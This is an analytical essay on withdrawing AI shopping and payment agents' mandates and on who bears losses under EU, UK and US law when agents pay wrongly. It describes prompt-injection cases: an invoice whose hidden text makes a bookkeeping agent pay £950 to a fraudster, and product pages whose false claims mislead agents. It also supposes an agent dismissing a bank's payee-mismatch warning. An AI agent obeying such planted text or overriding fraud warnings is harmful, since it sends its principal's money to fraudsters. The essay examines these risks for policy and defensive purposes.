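A permission can expire on a date written into it, or somebody can revoke it early. Anyone who reads the date can enforce an expiry, but news of a revocation has to reach everyone who might accept the permission. Revoking a mandate doesn't invalidate its signature, so a shop that checks only the signature and the date will accept a mandate that the customer has withdrawn. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that valid credentials in general may cover an action that the user has since forbidden, or an amount that another agent has already spent.

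The shop or wallet therefore needs to check the mandate's status when the agent tries to pay. One method is a status list, in which the issuer gives every credential a position and marks the ones it has revoked. The specification of Ardur, a small project on permissions for agents, requires a verifier to check such a list before relying on an agent's permission. Because a list covers many credentials, a shop that downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which customer it is serving.

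To save time, a shop or wallet may keep a copy of the list and refresh it at intervals. The mandate then stays usable until it expires or until the next refresh, whichever comes first:

min(7 days − 1 day, 1 hour) = 1 hour

| Check at the time of payment | Longest the mandate stays usable after Tuesday's withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Signature and date only | 6 days |
| Status list, refreshed every hour | 1 hour |
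| Live status check for each payment | The next payment fails |

These figures assume that the issuer updates the list as soon as the customer withdraws permission. A one-hour mandate would have the same worst-case delay as the hourly refresh, without any list.

Firms also need a rule for when the revocation list is unreachable. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, the checking program refuses every action if its revocation data is older than a set limit. This is safer for the customer, but an outage at the status service would also block genuine purchases. When one firm relies on another's check, it helps to know how old the result is. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents, each result includes its source, the time of the check and how fresh the data was.

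In the draft internet specification *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, Schrock (2026) observes that signed permissions for agents are appearing faster than ways to retract them. Schrock proposes a signed revocation statement that anyone can verify offline. A shop that has the statement can be sure the permission was withdrawn, but a shop without one can't assume the permission is still valid, so live checks would still be necessary.

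### What AP2 leaves to implementers

AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and one of its example mandates lasts an hour. An hour suits an agent that shops immediately, but an agent that watches for a price drop for a week would need seven daily approvals or 168 hourly ones, enough to cause approval fatigue. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can outlast the purchase it was for, because it expires at a set time rather than when the task ends.

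Receipts partly address this problem, because once an agent has a receipt for an accepted purchase, it must narrow the open mandate or stop using it. But a shop cannot learn from that receipt, or from a rejection receipt, that the customer has changed their mind.

AP2's rules for checking a mandate cover the signatures, the match between the open and closed versions, and the constraints. They include no step for checking whether the customer has withdrawn the mandate, and none of the four general error codes means "revoked". The security requirements that Aviv and colleagues set for AP2 also don't require verifiers to reject explicitly withdrawn mandates, only expired and replayed ones.

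Under AP2's own rules, a developer could close the gap by defining a new constraint that requires a status check. But shops must treat an unfamiliar constraint as failed, so at first almost every shop would refuse the order or ask for the customer.

Until shops check a mandate's status, one practical way for the customer to stop an unused mandate is to have the agent's provider disable the agent's private key. Nobody can turn the open mandate into an order without that key. This is quick if the provider keeps the key on its own servers, but it won't help if somebody has copied the key or the customer no longer trusts the provider.

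The wallet is the better place to withdraw permission, because it must release a payment token for each purchase the agent makes. If the mandate permits only one payment method, held in one wallet, that wallet can block every further purchase no matter what the shops check. It can also cancel tokens it has already released.

The customer should keep proof of the withdrawal. AP2's dispute checks compare mandates, hashes and receipts, and these would all still match for a purchase made after the withdrawal. *Mandato* handles this better because the customer signs the withdrawal and the system adds it to the log.

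### Token controls and bank dashboards

A card network can block an agent's token at every shop at once, but a customer who has given agents tokens through several wallets may have no single list of them. For open banking, banks will have to provide such a list under the EU's new Payment Services Regulation. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires a dashboard in the bank's normal interface showing each ongoing permission that covers multiple or recurring payments. For each permission, the dashboard must show the licensed provider's name, the account, the purpose and the period of validity.

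The customer can withdraw access for one provider or all of them at any time, free of charge, and can restore it within 48 hours. The dashboard must keep a record of withdrawn permissions for two years, which would settle some disputes about who withdrew what. The bank must tell the provider about a withdrawal "without undue delay". The regulation sets no exact time limit, but the bank can act on its own record before it tells the provider.

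Withdrawing permission through the agent's app is less certain. The regulation forbids banks from verifying a customer's consent to a payment initiation provider, so if the provider fails to pass on a withdrawal, the bank may carry out the provider's next request. The regulation also forbids banks from prompting customers to withdraw consent. This keeps banks from steering customers away from competitors, but it could be a problem when a bank notices an agent spending unusually. The bank can still deny a provider access if it has evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent use.

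Card tokens, AP2 mandates and shop logins do not have to appear on the customer's permissions dashboard, so an agent that pays by card could spend the customer's money without being listed there.

Customers can also use controls that restrict their own payments as well as the agent's. Once a customer reports unauthorized use of a card or other payment instrument, the bank must prevent all further use of it. The bank must accept such reports at all hours, but it has to offer human help only during business hours. The customer can also lower a spending limit.

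### When a payment becomes irrevocable

Article 64 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (PSD2, 2015) lets a payer withdraw consent at any time until the payment becomes irrevocable. If the payer withdraws consent to a series of payments, every later payment in the series is considered unauthorized. Article 80 sets the deadlines for withdrawing consent, and Articles 49 and 66 of the new regulation keep both rules with few changes.

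| Kind of payment | When the customer loses the right to cancel alone |
|---|---|
| Transfer that the customer orders from the bank | When the bank receives the order |
| Transfer through a payment initiation provider | When the customer consents to the provider starting it |
| Card payment through a shop | When the customer consents to the shop taking it |
| Direct debit | At the end of the business day before the agreed day |
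| Transfer set for a future date | At the end of the business day before the agreed day |

After the deadline, the customer can withdraw permission only if the payment firms involved agree. For direct debits and for payments through a shop or an initiation provider, the payee must agree too.

It is unclear how these deadlines apply to an open mandate. If signing it on Monday counts as consent to pay whichever permitted shop the agent later chooses, the customer is too late to withdraw on Tuesday, even if the agent has not yet placed an order. It seems more natural to treat consent to a particular payment as complete only when the agent presents a closed mandate, in which case Tuesday's withdrawal is in time. But if the wallet does not receive the withdrawal, the payment may still go through on Friday even though it is legally unauthorized, and the customer would then have a claim for a refund.

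Payment speed matters most after the order has gone out. With an ordinary transfer in the EU, the money may take until the end of the next business day to arrive. Under the new regulation, a bank that has good reason to suspect fraud must suspend the transfer and make reasonable efforts to reach the payer within that time. With an instant transfer, the bank has ten seconds to refuse and does not have to contact the payer first. Under the regulation, an unusual order is also not in itself a reason to suspect fraud, so if an agent is misled into an odd but plausible purchase, the payment is likely to go through.

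A card payment is no easier to revoke than an instant transfer, but it is easier to undo. The shop can cancel it before sending the goods, and the customer can later dispute it through the card issuer, which may reclaim the money from the shop. An agent with permission to send instant transfers therefore needs tighter controls before each payment than one that pays by card.

### Permission passed to another agent

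A shopping agent may hand part of its task to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a case in which a customer wants one item, but two agents are each given permission to buy it. To prevent two purchases, the system has to reserve the item for one agent before that agent orders, much as a wallet reserves money against a budget. If the customer withdraws permission, both agents have to stop, including one that the customer may not know about.

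*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) handles withdrawal by giving the user's permission a version number. Every request carries the number that was current when the agent received its authority, and the program that enforces the rules refuses any request whose number is out of date. If the shoe permission is version 4 and the customer withdraws it, the number becomes 5. The program then refuses a purchasing agent that presents version 4 on Friday, even if nobody told the agent about the withdrawal.

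The enforcing firm still has to know the current number, so the method depends on a status check. The method can also stop more than the customer intended. Raising the budget from €120 to €150, for example, changes the permission, so orders already waiting under the old version need fresh authorization.

AP2's current specification doesn't cover passing mandates between shopping agents. A developer who adds this feature has to decide how a withdrawal reaches every agent in the chain. No system can take back information that an agent has already shared, such as the customer's address.

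### Credentials saved in a browser

An agent that works in the customer's browser often has no separate permission that can be withdrawn. It uses the customer's own logins and stored cards, so blocking a login also blocks the customer.

Removing the agent is enough if it ran only on the customer's computer and sent no credentials elsewhere. If its provider holds copies of the credentials, the customer has to sign out all other sessions and change the password at each shop, because a new password does not always end an open session. If the agent has read a full card number, the bank may need to replace the card. A customer whose agent had access to ten shops could have to secure ten accounts, whereas a token issued for that agent could be cancelled with one request to the wallet.

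### An agent that acts faster than alerts

A payment alert normally arrives after the payment. Suppose an agent pays €80 every ten seconds, nothing limits its total spending, and the customer reads the first alert after 20 minutes. By then the agent has made 120 payments, worth €9,600. Withdrawing the agent's permission instantly would not recover that money, and if the permission's status is refreshed only hourly, the agent could make many more payments before the withdrawal takes effect.

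A faster alert shortens this delay, but the customer still has to look at the phone. The EU regulation's approach to spending limits is better. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, and the bank must immediately notify the customer of the request. The customer therefore has time to object if someone else uses their session to request a higher limit. Customers may opt out of the delay, but the opt-out also takes effect only after four hours.

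A wallet could use a similar delay for an agent's payments. Ordinary code could release the first payment immediately and hold any second payment made within the hour until the customer approves it. The delay wouldn't affect an agent buying one pair of shoes, but it would stop a runaway agent after the first €80 payment, even if the customer was asleep.

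## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly?

A customer who stops a runaway agent after its first €80 payment still needs to recover the €80. Whether anyone must refund it depends mainly on whether the customer authorized the payment and whether a fraudster deceived the customer into making it. The bank normally bears the loss if the customer did not authorize the payment. Otherwise the customer normally bears it, unless a special scheme protects people tricked by fraudsters. Both facts are hard to establish when an agent pays, because the customer agreed to something broader than the specific payment and the fraudster may have deceived only the software.

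Whether a fraud victim gets a refund can depend on whether the victim or their agent was deceived. When the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley collapsed, Next bought the brand and its website closed. Fraudsters then set up copycat shops, and in June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT including some of them in its answers to shopping questions, according to RUSI. A customer who follows a link to one of these shops and pays by bank transfer has personally been deceived and can probably get a refund. If the customer's agent finds and pays the same shop, the customer may never have seen the site, and a refund for the same loss is much less certain.

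### The invoice with hidden text

RUSI's commentary of 2 December describes a hypothetical microbusiness whose agent may pay everyday bills of less than £1,000 without asking. A fraudster emails the firm an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays it. The owner has not approved this payment or clicked on anything malicious. An invoice for £950, for example, would be under the agent's limit.

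The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance. If an owner let an agent pay invoices, the bank can therefore argue that a wrong payment by the agent was authorized. RUSI says this depends on what the owner agreed to. Permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details would not cover a payment to a stranger's account, but permission to choose who gets paid arguably would.

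The owner also has to show that the bank was bound by the limit. The regulations require a payer to consent in the form agreed with the payment service provider, so a limit that the owner gave only to the agent may not count. A supplier list held by the bank would count, and the bank could use it to block the payment. An AP2 mandate that names the permitted payees would be useful evidence for the same reason.

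If the payment was unauthorized, the bank must normally refund the £950 by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that the customer authorized the payment, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. Customers lose this protection if they fail, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep their credentials safe. The bank could argue that an owner who typed the firm's banking password into an agent did so, while an owner who connected the agent through a licensed payment initiation provider would be in a much better position.

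### Can a fraudster deceive a consumer through software?

If the payment was authorized, the owner can try the UK's reimbursement scheme for authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The scheme, mandatory since October 2024, covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, so the firm would qualify as a victim. But the definition of APP fraud requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into making the transfer, and RUSI points out that the rules don't explain how this applies when the target is software.

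There is a good argument that the scheme should apply when an agent is deceived. A company can only be deceived through whoever acts for it, so a fraudster who fools its bookkeeper has presumably deceived the company. A bank that treats the agent's payment as the owner's act should also accept that deceiving the agent deceives the owner. The argument against is that the scheme assumes a human victim. For example, a customer who ignores a bank's warning through gross negligence can lose the refund, and it is unclear whose negligence matters if an agent receives the warning and continues.

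British banks compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn of a mismatch. If an invoice lists a new account that does not belong to the supplier, this check might reveal it. An owner who saw the warning could stop the payment, but an agent might dismiss it to get the invoice paid, and the bank would have a record that it gave a warning.

The two routes to a refund also differ in who pays and how much.

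| | Unauthorized payment | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Highest refund | No cap | £85,000 per claim |
| Usual deadline | End of the next business day | Five business days |
| Deduction | Up to £35 in some cases | Up to £100 |
| Who pays | The customer's bank, at first | The sending and receiving firms, half each |

Without a deduction, each firm would pay £475 of the £950. The £85,000 cap is far above a single invoice, but an agent could exceed it by paying many. If each payment were £999, the 86th in one claim would take the total past the cap, and the owner would bear the excess.

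The scheme covers only transfers between UK accounts, not card payments or transfers abroad. RUSI concludes that an agent's payment may be too "authorised" for the first route and not human-led enough for the second. That describes the risk well, but a court or regulator could close much of the gap by taking the same view of the agent under both routes.

### The same invoice in the EU

An EU firm has much the same right to a refund of an unauthorized payment, because the UK rules came from PSD2. But PSD2 has no general equivalent of the British scheme for authorized payments, so more depends on whether the firm consented.

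The new Payment Services Regulation will add some protection once it applies. According to *Liability Moves Upstream*, a bulletin from the fraud-prevention company ThreatMark, payment service providers will have to reimburse victims of bank impersonation scams, and online platforms may be liable to those providers if they fail to remove reported fraudulent content. Neither rule helps much with the invoice, because the fraudster posed as a supplier, not the bank, and sent the text by email.

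A more promising part of the November 2025 deal treats a payment as unauthorized, and makes the provider liable for the full amount, if a fraudster initiates or alters the transaction. The firm could argue that the hidden text altered the payment by replacing the supplier's account with the fraudster's. The bank could answer that nobody altered anything, because the agent itself wrote the only order the bank received. Which argument is stronger may depend on timing. If the agent had already prepared a payment to the real supplier and then changed the account number, a fraudster altered the payment in a fairly ordinary sense. If the agent read the false details before preparing any payment, the fraud is the same, but the bank's argument is stronger.

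The rule is even less likely to cover the €115 running shoes, because the seller lied about a competing pair but did not start the payment or change its amount or payee. In the EU and the UK, the customer has a simpler remedy, since they can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. They can return the shoes and get the price back, perhaps minus postage, but they have to notice the €80 pair in time.

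### Regulation E and the borrowed login

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers who make debit card and other electronic payments from their accounts. They don't cover business accounts, so the invoice firm would have no claim under them. Under state commercial codes, a bank can generally hold a business responsible for a transfer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

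Suppose a consumer's agent pays household bills and sends $950 to a fraudster. Regulation E limits the consumer's loss if the transfer was unauthorized, meaning that someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. The limit is $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning about it, and usually $500 if they report it later. If they don't report the problem within 60 days of receiving a statement, the limit doesn't cover further losses that the bank could have prevented with a timely report.

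The regulation makes an exception for anyone the consumer gave the card or login to. Transfers by that person are authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The regulator's commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the consumer's instructions. If a consumer lends a debit card to a friend to buy $50 of groceries and the friend spends $300, the consumer bears the whole $300.

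An agent with the consumer's login looks a lot like a friend who was given it, and on this reading the consumer loses the full $950. But the exception for someone given the login concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization, and an agent is neither. The company that runs the agent is an organization, so the exception fits an agent on a provider's servers more easily than one on the consumer's own laptop. The consumer might also argue that the fraudster started the payment by manipulating the agent. That argument is difficult because the fraudster never held the login, and Regulation E distinguishes mainly between people who received it from the consumer and people who took it.

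Lawyers and banks disagree about how agent payments will affect banks. Lande (2026), writing for a law firm in *New Reg E Liability*, says agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. After a symposium that included technology companies and consumer advocates, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, said it was uncertain how the law applies to agent payments. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

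Credit cards give the customer more ways to object. The law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a purchase does not count as unauthorized if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent that the customer set up probably had some. The cardholder can also dispute a billing error, including a wrong amount or goods that never arrived, and can sometimes refuse to pay the issuer over an unresolved complaint against the seller. Regulation E has no equivalent right to withhold payment over bad goods, and the money has already left the account. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same difference in its account of a banking conference in November.

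In a chargeback, the card issuer reclaims the money from the merchant's side under the network's rules. If an agent was told to buy one item and bought two, the outcome could depend on what the issuer can prove. The merchant can show that it received and shipped an order for two, but the instruction to buy one may exist only in the agent provider's records.

### What American banks now write into their terms

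Several large banks have tried to settle by contract who bears the loss. In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorized by the customer, even when the agent misunderstands its instructions. If the agent leaks the login and somebody else uses it, Citi treats that person's actions as authorized too. Citi also takes on no duty to investigate whether the agent followed the customer's instructions.

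The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides. It also covers only access through Citi's website and app, so it may not cover an agent that pays a shop with a card network's token and never logs in to the bank.

Other banks' terms differ in ways that could matter to a customer.

| Bank | Takes effect | Treatment of an agent's actions | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | November 2026 | Counts them as the customer's, along with anything done with a login the agent leaks | Exempts Citi's own AI tools |
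| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | May treat requests through a third-party tool as the customer's | Can restrict or block some tools |
| Truist | 14 January 2027 | May treat its instructions as authorized | Ends when the customer changes the login or tells the bank to stop |

Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* permits agents only through connection methods the bank has approved, and it has not yet approved any. Truist's rule about notice resembles Regulation E's and is subject to applicable law. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) also holds customers responsible when someone they have given access acts through the bank's own AI tools.

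Four banks say they will not reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even if they were mistakes, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog article based on a TechCrunch report. JPMorgan and Bank of America announced their policies in October. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning.

Such terms can't remove rights that federal law gives consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates any agreement that waives them, and under the commentary to Regulation E a bank may not increase a consumer's liability for carelessness. Citi's rule on an agent's own mistakes may add little, since the exception for a borrowed login probably covers many of them already. Its rule on leaked logins goes further. If a thief steals a login from an agent's provider, the consumer has a good argument that Regulation E still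 limits the loss, because the consumer never gave the login to the thief.

Even where the terms would fail in court, they may discourage claims, because a customer who has agreed to be responsible may not realize that the law overrides that agreement. On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. The state has not announced a conclusion.

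### The case against each possible payer

The banks' case for making customers bear the loss is that customers choose the agent, decide how much access it gets and know what they told it to do, whereas the bank sees a valid login and a plausible payment. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is liable. The banks also have a competitive reason for caution. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Citi exempts its own tools from its restrictions, which weakens the argument about risk unless those tools are safer.

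The argument for making customers bear the loss is strongest when they gave an agent far more access than it needed, or ignored a loss they could see. It is weak when prompt injection caused the loss, because customers can't inspect the model, and in the shopping tests a model's price and developer did not indicate how well it resisted a false claim.

Banks could instead bear the losses, as they do under the British APP scheme. Freshfields suggests that regulators might use that scheme as a model for agents, but warns that providers' total exposure could be large because agents pay so quickly. For the £950 invoice, the scheme's rule that the receiving bank pays half makes sense, since that bank opened the fraudster's account and may be able to freeze it. That reasoning does not apply to the €115 shoes, because the money went to a real shop. Even the CBA, which represents banks, says the 1978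 limits on consumers' liability gave people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments.

Merchants already bear many card losses through chargebacks. That is fair when the shop misled the agent, but an honest shop that shipped exactly what the agent ordered has good reason to object to bearing the loss. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns merchants that dishonest customers could use agents to repeatedly buy goods, complain and claim refunds, and that banks might then blacklist shops with unusually many chargebacks. A rule that shops must always refund agents' mistakes would make this fraud easier.

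A New York enforcement attorney argued at the November conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. Providers choose the model, the defenses and the default limits, so they can do more than anyone else to prevent these errors. In tests, one model was misled in 73% of runs and another in about 1%, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. The rule would still require a way to establish what the customer's instructions were, and it would not help if the agent was free software with no company behind it. It would also not cover the €115 shoes if the provider could show that the customer had allowed up to €120.

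Current law rarely makes providers bear the loss. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), UK consumer law is likely to treat many AI errors as poor performance of a service, with remedies such as repeating the work or reducing the price. A price reduction does little for someone whose free agent sent £950 to a fraudster. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a payment to the wrong account.

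Contracts can shift some of the loss, and Freshfields suggests that financial institutions agree with agent developers on how to share it. Customers are at risk if each firm signs terms that limit only its own responsibility. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, an analysis by the law firm Ashfords, describes a payment involving an AI provider, an app, a wallet, a bank and a merchant, in which every contract places responsibility on someone else.

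Open banking handles unauthorized payments better. If a licensed payment initiation provider started the payment, the customer's bank must still refund the customer first, and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. Extending this rule to agent providers would spare the customer from working out which firm failed. But it would still be unclear when a misled agent's payment counts as unauthorized, and a bank would be reluctant to refund first if the provider had no license and no money.

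### Protection sold with the card

Card companies can promise more than the law requires. Visa and Mastercard offer cardholders zero liability for most unauthorized purchases, but those policies don't cover purchases that an agent had permission to make. American Express offers purchase protection specifically for agent purchases. This is easier for American Express because it is often both the issuer and the network, so it has fewer firms to argue with about who should pay.

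A card company's promise to refund agents' mistaken purchases could be fairly cheap. If one agent purchase in 1,000 went wrong and the company refunded each one in full, the refunds would cost 0.1% of agent spending, or 20 cents on an average purchase of $200. That is well below the fee merchants usually pay to accept a card. But the errors may come in clusters. One false claim on a popular product page could mislead thousands of agents running on the same model on the same day, and the card company would have to be ready to refund all of those purchases at once.

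How much the customer benefits depends on what counts as an error. If the agent buys an extra pair of socks, the error is easy to prove if the card company has the customer's instruction. The €115 shoes are a harder case, because they fit the instruction and the customer received them. A generous card company might refund the €35 difference, but it would then be paying for the agent's bad choice, and customers would have some incentive to blame the agent for every disappointing purchase.
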